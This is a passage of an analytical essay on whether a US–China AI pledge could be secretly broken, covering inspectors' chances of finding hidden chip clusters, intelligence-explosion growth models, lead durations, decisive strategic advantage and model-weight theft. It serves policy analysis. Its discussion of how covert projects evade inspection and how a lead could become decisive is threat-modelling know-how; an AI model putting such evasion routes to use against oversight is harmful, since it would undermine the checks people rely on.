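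The studies are hard to compare because they measure different things:

| Source | What could escape notice | Timing | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Possibly clusters of about 1,000 H100e; clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find | Inspectors register clusters above 10,000 on day 1, above 1,000 by day 10, above 100 by day 100 and above 16 by year 2 | Both governments help with the search and start tracking chips before the treaty begins |
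| Scher and Thiergart | No total; several sites of about 5,000 chips could together be dangerous | No estimate | A state with ample resources is trying to cheat |
| Baker and colleagues | No total; their methods are meant to catch the use of thousands of chips for several months | No estimate | Engineers still have to develop and test much of the equipment |
| *Additional research for Plan A* | 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of world AI compute; median 1.5 million H100e | China diverts chips for a year before the deal; no estimate of when the United States finds them | China hides chips competently and the United States enforces the plan competently |
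| Astral Codex Ten | 1.5 per cent of existing chips | More than a decade before the hidden chips could yield a decisive strategic advantage | Joint control of chip production and inspected data centres |

These timings don't show how long a secret project would go undetected. The timetable from Scher and colleagues covers two governments registering their chips in good faith. They list secret state projects as a separate problem, and inspectors would keep searching for them after the second year. The decade in the last row is how long the cheating state would need, but its project could be discovered well before then.

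Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote some of the scenario's text, applies the 1.5 per cent to each country's own chips, so that the United States could account for 98.5 per cent of China's. But the estimate quoted in the comments is a share of the world's compute. If China had a tenth of the world's compute, 1.4 per cent of the world total would be 14 per cent of China's. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast about the plan, report that about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large data centres that states could declare, but that figure describes where chips are when nobody has a reason to hide them.

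A small percentage can also be a lot of chips. The median of 1.5 million H100e is more than half of the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk gives for all of China, and 150 times the size of a cluster that Scher and colleagues think inspectors could find fairly easily. So the estimate assumes either many small sites or a few large ones that the United States suspects but can't prove to be violations. "Unambiguous evidence" is a strict standard, and American intelligence might notice something odd much earlier. The government would then have to decide whether to accuse China, demand an inspection or wait.

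The group admits to "substantial uncertainty" and says many of its members had different intuitions about covert projects. Its estimate is also specific to China, and it isn't obvious whether the United States could hide more or less. An American project could draw on a larger industry, and China would have trouble keeping track of every company in it. The United States also learns something about China's chip purchases from its own exports, while China has no comparable view of American purchases. But American employees can probably talk to journalists more safely than Chinese ones can, which would help China detect a secret project.

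The chance of staying hidden depends heavily on how long the project must be concealed. In the simplest of the payoff tables above, cheating on a faithful partner was worthwhile only if that chance was above one half. If the chance of discovery is d each year, independently of other years, the chance of staying hidden for n years is (1 − d)ⁿ. With a 20 per cent yearly chance of discovery, a three-year project has about an even chance of staying hidden, and a ten-year project has about an 11 per cent chance. To have better than even odds over ten years, a state would have to keep the yearly risk below about 7 per cent. If the hidden chips needed more than a decade, cheating would be a poor bet against even moderately good inspectors.

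The decade depends on the plan's other restrictions. A secret project can get ideas much more easily than chips, so the plan limits research on better algorithms and lets AI improve mainly through more compute, in data centres that both sides can watch. One reader asked what would stop the secret project from rediscovering the banned algorithms. The plan doesn't fully solve this problem, although a project with less compute could test fewer ideas. One of the planners writes in another reply under the post that covert projects become much more worrying if the deal starts when an intelligence explosion is already well under way. A state that hid 1.5 million H100e along with a model that could already do most AI research might need much less than ten years.

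Better algorithms also make smaller projects dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, work that needs the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years and 370 in three. Inspectors who can find a cluster of 10,000 may not find the smaller ones. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban some research as well as large training runs, which would give inspectors more to check.

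The value of a hidden stock of chips would also depend on what states had pledged. In Plan A, everyone else continues to build computers in the open, so 1.5 million hidden H100e become a shrinking share of the total. If both states instead promised to shut down their large data centres, a state that hid the same chips could become the world's leading AI power. Inspectors would have fewer chips to watch after a shutdown, but each one they missed would matter more.

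### What secrecy costs the cheat

A hidden project would have to use fewer chips than an open one. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that an open American effort could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027 if it pooled private companies' compute and spent as large a share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for each chip, a hidden project with 1.5 million H100e would need a little over four years for the same run, even if the chips worked together as smoothly as a single cluster. Chips scattered among many sites would probably take longer. The project would also struggle to replace chips that failed. How much this would slow its research depends on whether better software can make up for missing hardware, which is discussed in the next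 section.

Recruiting would also be harder for a secret project. Katzke and Futerman expect that extreme security, such as close surveillance of staff and computers cut off from outside networks, could deter the best researchers. Recruits have to give up publishing and may not be able to tell colleagues where they work. A government could order people to take part, but reluctant employees are more likely to leak. The project could avoid some of these problems by using AI in place of people, if its AI was already good enough.

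A secret model also brings in no sales revenue. An open developer can fund part of its next model with income from its last one, but a state has to pay for a secret project's chips and electricity from its budget and hide the spending from auditors and foreign analysts. The project also lacks the millions of users who would find the model's mistakes and supply data on the tasks they want done. The lack of users matters less for work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, where developers already train models on the models' own attempts. It matters more for tasks whose results show up only in use. Losing sales and data would also weaken the economic feedback examined in a later section.

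A secret project that doesn't serve customers has one advantage over an open developer, because it can use all its chips for research. The open developer has to set many aside to run the models it sells.

These disadvantages apply mainly to a separate, secret facility. A company that hides only its best model can keep selling the models the pledge allows. It keeps its revenue, most of its user data and its existing staff, and it can recruit openly for its ordinary business. It gives up only what the hidden model would have earned. Hiding only the best model is therefore the violation that is hardest to detect and requires the smallest sacrifice. Both countries could do it, since each has companies that sell advanced AI.

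## Whether automated AI research would make the lead grow by itself

A company that keeps its best model private can use it to do AI research. How far this puts the cheating state ahead depends on whether the research speeds itself up.

The feedback works as a loop:

1. AI systems do research on AI. They propose ideas, write code, run experiments and interpret the results.
2. The research produces better software, which includes algorithms, training data and methods of running models.
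3. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones.
4. The larger or more capable workforce goes back to the first step.

If this loop makes progress accelerate rapidly on existing chips, the result is called a software intelligence explosion. It suits a secret project better than an acceleration that needs new hardware, because chip purchases and power lines are hard to hide. It would also be quicker because, as Chan and colleagues note, a developer can use an improved system almost immediately, while new chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

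Chan and colleagues base their estimate of millions of AI researchers on the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that OpenAI's chips can generate, about 10 trillion a day. On a benchmark of AI research, models used about half a million tokens on tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, which they say could be off by a factor of ten either way. A project with a tenth of OpenAI's compute would still have about two million. But these researchers would all need chips to test their ideas, and good ideas might become scarce.

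### How fast progress could accelerate

Most work on this question adapts a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research drives growth. Let A be the level of software, so that doubling A halves the compute needed for a given result, and let L be the amount of research labour. Then

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures what extra researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r.

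Now let AI do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A varies as

A^k, where k = λ − β

If r is above 1, k is positive and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, k is negative and progress slows, even though AI does all the work.

Suppose that λ is 1 and r is 1.75. Then β is about 0.57 and k is about 0.43, so each doubling of software raises the pace of progress by about 35 per cent. Suppose also that software doubles every six months at the start, which is an initial growth rate of 1.39 a year (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by half a year). The time it takes for the pace to rise M-fold is

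(1 − 1/M) / (k × initial growth rate)

A tenfold rise in the pace of software progress takes 0.9 / (0.43 × 1.39), or about 1.5 years. Software improves about 215-fold in that time, compared with about 8-fold if the pace stays constant.

The number 215 makes the first 18 months look more alarming than they are, because the same improvement would have taken just under four years at the old pace. A cheating state whose rival stood still would therefore be about four years ahead, compared with 1.5 years without feedback. The lead becomes extraordinary only after those 18 months, when each month brings at least ten months' worth of progress at the old pace. In the formula, software becomes infinitely good about two months after that point. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone in the field believes this would really happen. Something would stop the acceleration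 first, and the size of the lead depends largely on when, which can't be calculated from the formula.

The example makes several other assumptions:

- AI can already do every part of the research, and more efficient software means proportionally more research.
- The fixed stock of chips is enough for experiments, however many AI researchers want to run them.
- r stays at 1.75 while software improves 215-fold.
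- Each round of research can start at once, however long a training run takes.
- λ is 1. If it were 0.5 with the same r, k would be half as large and the tenfold rise would take three years.

A covert project would probably have less compute. If its initial pace is proportional to its compute, a project with a tenth of the compute takes ten times as long. Automation might also give a one-off boost when millions of automated researchers first start work. The third row of this table assumes a fivefold boost, which is a guess. The last column assumes a 20 per cent chance of discovery each year.

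| Project | Software doubles at first every | Time until the pace rises tenfold | Chance of staying hidden that long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compute | 6 months | 1.5 years | 71% |
| A tenth of the compute | 5 years | 15 years | 3% |
| A tenth of the compute, after a fivefold boost | 1 year | 3 years | 51% |

The covert project in the second row would fall far behind any rival that was still working. Over 15 years, it would double its software fewer than eight times, while an open developer at the old steady pace would do so 30 times. In the third row, the covert project ends up ahead of a steady open developer, but only by a factor of about three. A small secret data centre is therefore a weak threat in this model unless rivals have stopped or the initial boost is large. The first row is closer to a company that uses a hidden model inside its ordinary data centres.

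### Where the estimates of r come from

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives the most useful estimates of r. It compares research effort with the speed of software improvement in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models, using the number of published papers as a stand-in for effort. Its central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent interval for language models runs from about 1.1 to 3.2, but the intervals for the other two fields start well below 1, at 0.7 and 0.4.

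Chan and colleagues average these results to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and assume that software initially doubles every 4.5 months. The pace would then rise tenfold in about 17 months, after which a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks. But a λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, whereas researchers working in parallel usually duplicate some effort. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold rise would take about 40 per cent longer.

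Counting papers is a crude way to measure research, because a paper in one field can help another. Language models commonly use "residual connections", for example, an idea inspired by work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant. They think counting academic research properly might raise r, because academia has probably grown more slowly than the AI companies. Chan and colleagues describe an error in the other direction. Compute grew rapidly throughout the period, so some of the progress credited to better software may have come from more chips. A secret project with a fixed number of chips would not make that part of the progress.

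Ho and Whitfill's second method compares the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research inputs at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. In continuous yearly rates, spending on compute grew at about 1.3, staff at 0.85 and software efficiency at 1.1. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight, inputs grew at about 1.15. Dividing software growth by input growth gives an r of about 0.96. On this estimate, progress would fade slowly instead of accelerating. The first method put r above 1, so we can't be confident about which side of 1 it is on.

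In arguing against an intelligence explosion, Thorstad emphasizes that good ideas tend to become harder to find. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. This is a good reason to expect β to be positive, but an explosion is still possible if the AI workforce grows fast enough to compensate. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes from the empirical evidence that it could grow that fast.

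A deeper problem with applying Jones's model to AI is that economists have tested it where inputs and outputs grow by a few per cent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would increase them by orders of magnitude within a few years. The model also has no limit on how much research can happen at once, so an infinite number of researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes, though real researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish. Because A measures efficiency, the model mostly describes AI researchers becoming more numerous rather than more intelligent. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinite copies of GPT-2, an early language model, would arguably have little effect on the world. If a more intelligent researcher can do what no number of ordinary ones can, the model may understate the acceleration.

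### Running out of chips for experiments

Researchers need compute to test their ideas. Ho and Whitfill consider a case where compute accounts for two-thirds of research input. Then 1 per cent more AI labour adds only a third of 1 per cent to research, so they divide every estimate of r by three, and all the central estimates fall below 1. In the worked example, k drops from 0.43 to −0.24 and each doubling of software takes about 18 per cent longer than the one before, so AI would still be improving AI, but without an explosion.

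This correction assumes a particular degree of substitution between labour and compute. The problem is milder if careful thought can replace many experiments, and worse if every idea needs its own large experiment. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure that degree of substitution at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years, and they looked at how far the companies responded by using more compute per employee. Labour and compute are good substitutes if a 1 per cent change in their relative prices changes the ratio of compute to labour by more than 1 per cent.

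In Whitfill and Wu's first model, the response is 2.58 per cent, so AI labour could make up for a shortage of chips. Their second model counts experiments near the size of the largest AI models, which become more expensive as those AI models grow. In this version, the response is about −0.1, which is impossible in the theory and statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they can also run more large experiments. Whitfill and Wu consider an explosion plausible if the first model is right and implausible if the second is, and they don't choose between the two.

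They had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also lacked figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute. The exact ratio doesn't matter if it stayed constant, but they warn that a changing ratio could badly distort the second result. The first result is also uncertain, because it falls from 2.58 to 0.89 in one of their checks, which calculates the price of compute differently.

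A shortage of compute could also limit an explosion without preventing it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a standard economic formula in which labour and compute are fairly poor substitutes. With an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers, software progress becomes about 30 times faster under this formula. A year of progress at today's pace would then take less than two weeks, which is more than enough for a dangerous lead. But the cap on speed is very sensitive to how well labour replaces compute. Forethought's case corresponds to a response of about 0.83 per cent on Whitfill and Wu's scale. At 0.5 per cent, with equal weight on labour and compute, progress could at most double in speed.

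The ratio of labour to compute in AI research has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit, which gives some reason to doubt such low caps. This evidence is weaker if large experiments are the scarce input, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model. Researchers can already use small experiments to predict some results at larger scales, and AI might improve these predictions. But Chan and colleagues conclude that the data aren't sufficient to settle the question.

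A small secret project might also benefit less from algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that better algorithms have made the main stage of training about 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale. At these rates, training would become 16 times as efficient over three years for a large developer and about three times as efficient for a small one. A hidden project might therefore discover excellent algorithms that it lacked the chips to exploit. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they were building ever larger models, and a project with few chips would look for different methods.

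### Training time, data and human work

Ord calls the time it takes to go once round the loop the "generation time". Engineers can change the software around a model in seconds, but better methods for the main stage of training take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. Ord shows that however much each generation improves on the last, progress can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. He thinks it very unlikely that the generation time can get arbitrarily close to zero.

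He suggests that an explosion might go through several phases, and that the runaway phase would be temporary. At first, people do the research and progress is exponential, at the familiar rate. As AI takes over the research, it shortens the loop and progress accelerates. Once the loop can't get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again, but much faster. Finally it levels off, when the AI runs out of data, reaches the limits of its chips or design, or approaches the limits of intelligence itself.

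Even so, a shorter loop would make a fixed time gap far more serious. Suppose each generation improves software by 30 per cent and a rival is six months behind. If a generation takes three months, the leader is two generations ahead and its software is about 1.7 times as good. If a generation takes two weeks, the leader is 13 generations ahead and its software is about 30 times as good.

Two weeks would be a big change from today. Chan and colleagues report that large training runs can take three months or more. Developers can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, and more efficient training would shorten the runs. Nobody knows how much either method can reduce the wait.

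The supply of training data may also limit progress. Chan and colleagues expect the stock of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Developers can get around this by training models on their own attempts at tasks where a computer can check the results. This partly works for AI research, since an AI can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improved. In biology, the AI would often have to wait for real-world results, which are slower and more expensive to get. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that rapid self-improvement is more likely to come first in narrow areas such as software and mathematics. A state could then have AI that was excellent at designing AI but much less capable at other work the state needed done.

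Partial automation could also produce a burst of progress that soon stops. Suppose two necessary parts of a training process each use half the compute. If AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one part but can't improve the other, the total falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues call such bursts "growth spurts". Even people inside the project might be unable to tell the start of a spurt from the start of an explosion.

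Research tasks that only people can do limit how much AI can speed up a project. If they take up a tenth of the project's time and nobody can speed them up, unlimited AI labour makes the whole project at most ten times faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a combination of many tasks that can't easily replace one another. Greater efficiency gives the project more AI labour from each chip, and greater capability reduces the share of tasks left to people. Extra copies of the same AI would do little to reduce that share. Relying on people for these tasks would be a particular problem for a secret project, which has trouble recruiting. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it can't show whether automating every task would cause an intelligence explosion.

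People also disagree about how much of research AI would have to master. In the newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert argued that research could accelerate as quickly as in *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast, only if the only bottlenecks were using compute efficiently and the difficulty of implementing ideas. A reader replied that the forecast assumes AI will beat people at research as a whole, so it doesn't depend on faster coding alone. The reader also thought the forecast was too optimistic about what superhuman coders could do by themselves, and expected them to speed up research about threefold.

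### How far automation had gone by late 2026

AI is already doing a lot of the work at the leading companies. Chan and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues collect these figures, all of which come from the companies or workers concerned:

| Measure | Reported change or level | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote | From low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
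| Share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision | From 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August | Anthropic |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | Roughly 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute that went to running its own coding AI | 100-fold rise in the six months to July 2026 | OpenAI |
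| Gain in productivity from using AI | About 4 times | Anthropic staff |
| Gain in productivity from using AI | 1.4 to 2 times | Technical workers surveyed by METR, which tests AI systems |

None of these figures measures how much faster AI itself is improving. AI could write 80 per cent of the code, and progress could still be limited by the time people spend waiting for experiments to finish or deciding what to try next. Productivity is a closer measure, but people judge their own productivity poorly. Early in 2025, a study by Becker and colleagues found that AI made engineers less productive.

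Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI is now useful enough for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They calculate that for progress to accelerate this way, each extra point on the index would have to make research at least 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Even if the fourfold productivity gain reported by Anthropic's staff were accurate, it would amount to only about 9 per cent per point. Reaching 15 per cent would have required a more than ninefold gain. Using METR's survey figures, the increase would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point.

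This suggests that progress is not yet self-sustaining. But the 15 per cent threshold assumes that r is 1. If r is 1.75, as in the worked example, the threshold falls to about 9 per cent, roughly equal to the reported gain. Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely too high, so the true figure is probably below even the lower threshold. They also find that the gain from each point has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues also expect the gap to narrow.

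AI's judgement about research seems to be improving too. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at deciding what to do next in a project. Cunningham and colleagues report that the AI's choice was better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. Choosing what to work on is one of the tasks that people might otherwise have to keep doing. However, Anthropic ran this comparison itself. Chan and colleagues also note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

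Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected coding assistants to develop gradually into autonomous AI developers, but they disagreed about what would follow. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies, who know more about the latest systems but may also be more inclined to believe their work is important. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations, so the numbers don't represent the whole field.

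The larger survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked about an explosion in technology generally, in which progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI taking over nearly all research and development. Since 2016, respondents have typically given the argument for this a 41 to 60 per cent chance of being broadly right. More specific forecasts tend to be lower. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that the combined growth of compute and software efficiency would triple in speed by 2029, and expert forecasters gave 8 per cent. Jack Clark of Anthropic has since given a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. Such a system might not cause an explosion if r turned out to be below 1 or chips ran short.

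A secret project needs self-sustaining progress more than an open developer does, because the open developer can keep adding staff and chips. A Chinese project that started from behind would have only hidden resources to get it through the stage when progress requires many people and experiments. It could still reach self-sustaining progress first if the United States kept the pledge and stopped with a model just short of that point.

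## How long a lead lasts before rivals catch up

A secret project that pulls ahead gains little if its rivals soon catch up. The importance of a lead of a few months depends on how fast AI is improving. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a rival four months behind is less than 5 points behind. At ten times that pace, it would be about 47 points behind, which is more than the improvement of about 35 points from GPT-4, released in March 2023, to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026.

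### Why a steady delay can become a growing gap

If a rival repeats everything the leader does a fixed number of months later, the time gap stays constant, but the capability gap grows whenever progress accelerates. In the worked example from the previous section, r is 1.75 and software efficiency doubles every six months at first. Initially, the leader's software is twice as efficient as that of a rival six months behind. By the time the leader's pace has risen tenfold, its software is about 25 times as efficient as the rival's, although the rival is still only six months behind.

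A state that has paused doesn't even keep the time gap constant, because it falls another month behind every month. This table applies the same example to a complying state that stops at the level from which the cheating state continues:

| Months since the complying state stopped | Cheating state's pace, compared with the start | Progress missed, in months at the old pace | Cheating state's advantage in software efficiency |
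|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.4 times | 7 | 2.3 times |
| 12 | 2.5 times | 18 | 8 times |
| 18 | 10 times | 46 | 215 times |

After six months, the complying state has missed about seven months of ordinary progress. Chinese models have trailed American ones by the same amount on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI. If the complying state discovered the cheating at that point, restarted development, and then progressed exactly as the cheat had, it would stay six months behind, and within another year the cheat's software would be 25 times as good. To close the gap, it would have to progress faster than the cheat did. It might manage this, since it could use all its chips openly while the cheat was still hiding its own.

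These figures assume that the cheating state has plenty of compute and that its progress really does feed on itself.

### Kokotajlo's argument from history

Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a lead could become decisive even if AI progress speeds up gradually. He started from Paul Christiano's expectation that the arrival of advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. He imagined the Germany of 1939 attacking the world of 1910, and noted that ironclad steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If events move 10 to 100 times faster, he reasoned, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be worth as much as 30 years were then.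 He gave at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project in such a future could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

The comparison with 1910 is hard to assess. Germany's tanks would soon have needed more fuel and spare parts than the industry of 1910 could supply. A country 30 years ahead in everything from steel to aircraft also has a much broader advantage than one that is ahead only in AI.

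Kokotajlo argued, in reply to a common objection, that a single project can stay ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, because it can use everyone else's published ideas as well as its own secret ones. For example, suppose that each year the world publishes 100 useful ideas, the leader finds another 10 and keeps them secret, and its closest rival finds 8 and keeps them secret. After five years, the leader has 550 ideas and the rival has 540, even though the leader produced only 50 of its 550 ideas. If having more ideas also speeds up research, the leader's advantage grows faster still.

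The leader also has to keep its ideas secret long enough. Kokotajlo expected leaks and successful spying to become only slightly more common, even if technology advanced 10 to 100 times faster, because the people and institutions involved would be much the same. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. England tried and failed to stop its early industrial technology from spreading abroad, but Kokotajlo thought whole economies leak far more than AI projects do.

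Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument. He had observed that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are fairly common today and assumed that a project could keep one as the world sped up. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* says his "big mistake" was to confuse a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose that the leader has 30 ideas its rival lacks and the rival gains 10 ideas a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If progress becomes ten times faster, the rival gains 100 ideas a year, and the same 30 ideas give a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 300 secret ideas. Kokotajlo now thinks that, other things being equal, keeping a three-year lead would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been during the twentieth century.

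He illustrates the mistake with two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This is what happens if every project keeps all its ideas to itself. If 90 per cent of the leading car's acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, representing public research, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

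One reader asked whether dominance might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and called his model "a bit janky". But the original argument still fails if the lead is measured in ideas. If it takes 300 secret ideas to dominate the world, a project with 30 doesn't have enough, however fast everyone is moving.

The retraction weakens the case for worrying about a broken pledge less than the case for worrying about an open race. In an open race, most of a leader's new ideas may come from elsewhere. Under a pledge, the complying state has stopped its most advanced research, so the cheating state would have to produce most of its own progress, perhaps with automated research, and its rival would get little of it. Even after the retraction, Kokotajlo thought that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff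 lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive strategic advantage. The only state still working at the frontier could have a much larger share than that. However, it would lose the ideas it used to get from its rival's researchers, so it might progress more slowly than in an open race.

Christiano, whose view Kokotajlo set out to challenge, had fewer doubts about states than about companies. The review quotes him as agreeing that it "wouldn't be crazy" for a major power to pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated.

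### How quickly rivals catch up today

Leads in commercial AI have been short since 2024. GPT-4 had the highest score on the Capabilities Index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between then and June 2026. They typically led for about seven weeks, and none led for as long as 100 days.

This record makes the companies' leads look shorter than they were, because it tracks individual models rather than companies. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, then OpenAI's o1 led for another 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months. Epoch AI also counts any improvement as a change of leader, even one too small to be statistically significant.

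The lag between American and Chinese models is more relevant to a pledge between the two countries. The leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are mostly Chinese, and researchers often compare them with the best closed models, which only their developers can copy. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes this comparison for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a more recent estimate, from October 2026.

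| Models that are behind | What they are compared with | Delay | Period or models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | American models, overall ability | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | From 2023 to late 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models | Closed models, overall ability | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months | Released by June 2026 | AISI |
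| GLM-5.3 | Closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 | Epoch AI |

The four-month figure is probably too low. Epoch AI treats an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed model is significantly better. The average difference between the two groups was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise their public scores. The leading companies don't always release their best models, so the comparison leaves out the kind of model that a cheating state would hide.

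The lag also depends on the task. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. AISI found that it did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer simulations of this kind. In AISI's tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. The British and American governments later tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, on exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in this test but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

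Anthropic's lead on The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated networks, lasted only weeks. An attacker has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, and by May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it too. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

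OpenAI must already have been well on the way to a similar model when Anthropic finished first. It released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, too soon to have built it in response, because large training runs alone can take three months or more. Z.ai was further behind. Two months later, its GLM-5.2 kept up with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI warns that the four-to-seven-month lag doesn't predict whether open models will match the sudden jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. The simulated networks have no active defenders, so finishing one doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended network.

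A complying state would be in a worse position than OpenAI was, because it would not have a similar model almost ready. Well-funded companies working at full speed with similar chips and ideas usually reach similar results within months of one another, but their record doesn't show how quickly a state could catch up with a secret project after a year of keeping a pledge. That record also comes from a period in which the best scores rose at a steady rate, so it contains no example of a follower trying to catch a leader whose progress was accelerating.

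Researchers also date a model from its release, so the published lags leave out any months that a company spends using it in private.

If China is still about seven months behind the United States and took another six months to discover American cheating, it would then be about 13 months behind. If China cheated while the United States stopped, its secret project would need about seven months just to catch up, even if it matched the previous American pace, and the Americans could discover it during that time. Other countries could do little to restrain either cheat at first, since every frontier model since 2023 has been American and most of the closest open models are Chinese.

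### Stealing the model

A rival could also catch up by stealing the model weights. A state that already has suitable chips could start using them almost at once, whereas the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce plutonium after stealing plans for the atomic bomb.

In a podcast interview published by Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo says that security experts at major AI companies have told him the Chinese Communist Party has probably already penetrated those companies. This claim is second-hand, the experts are anonymous, and penetrating a company falls far short of being able to copy its best model. Still, if the experts are right, an American project that relied on one of these companies could not count on keeping its lead.

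Automation could make spying harder, since foreign agents would have fewer employees to bribe, blackmail or recruit, and fewer people would need access to the weights. It wouldn't stop hackers, though, because the weights have to be on the machines that run the model, and a project with millions of AI researchers needs a lot of machines. Hacking tools are also improving quickly, as the results from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 show. The cheating state could use its secret model to find and fix weaknesses in its own security, and the further ahead the model was, the more it would help. Theft is therefore most likely to succeed early, before the secret model is much better than the rival's own models.

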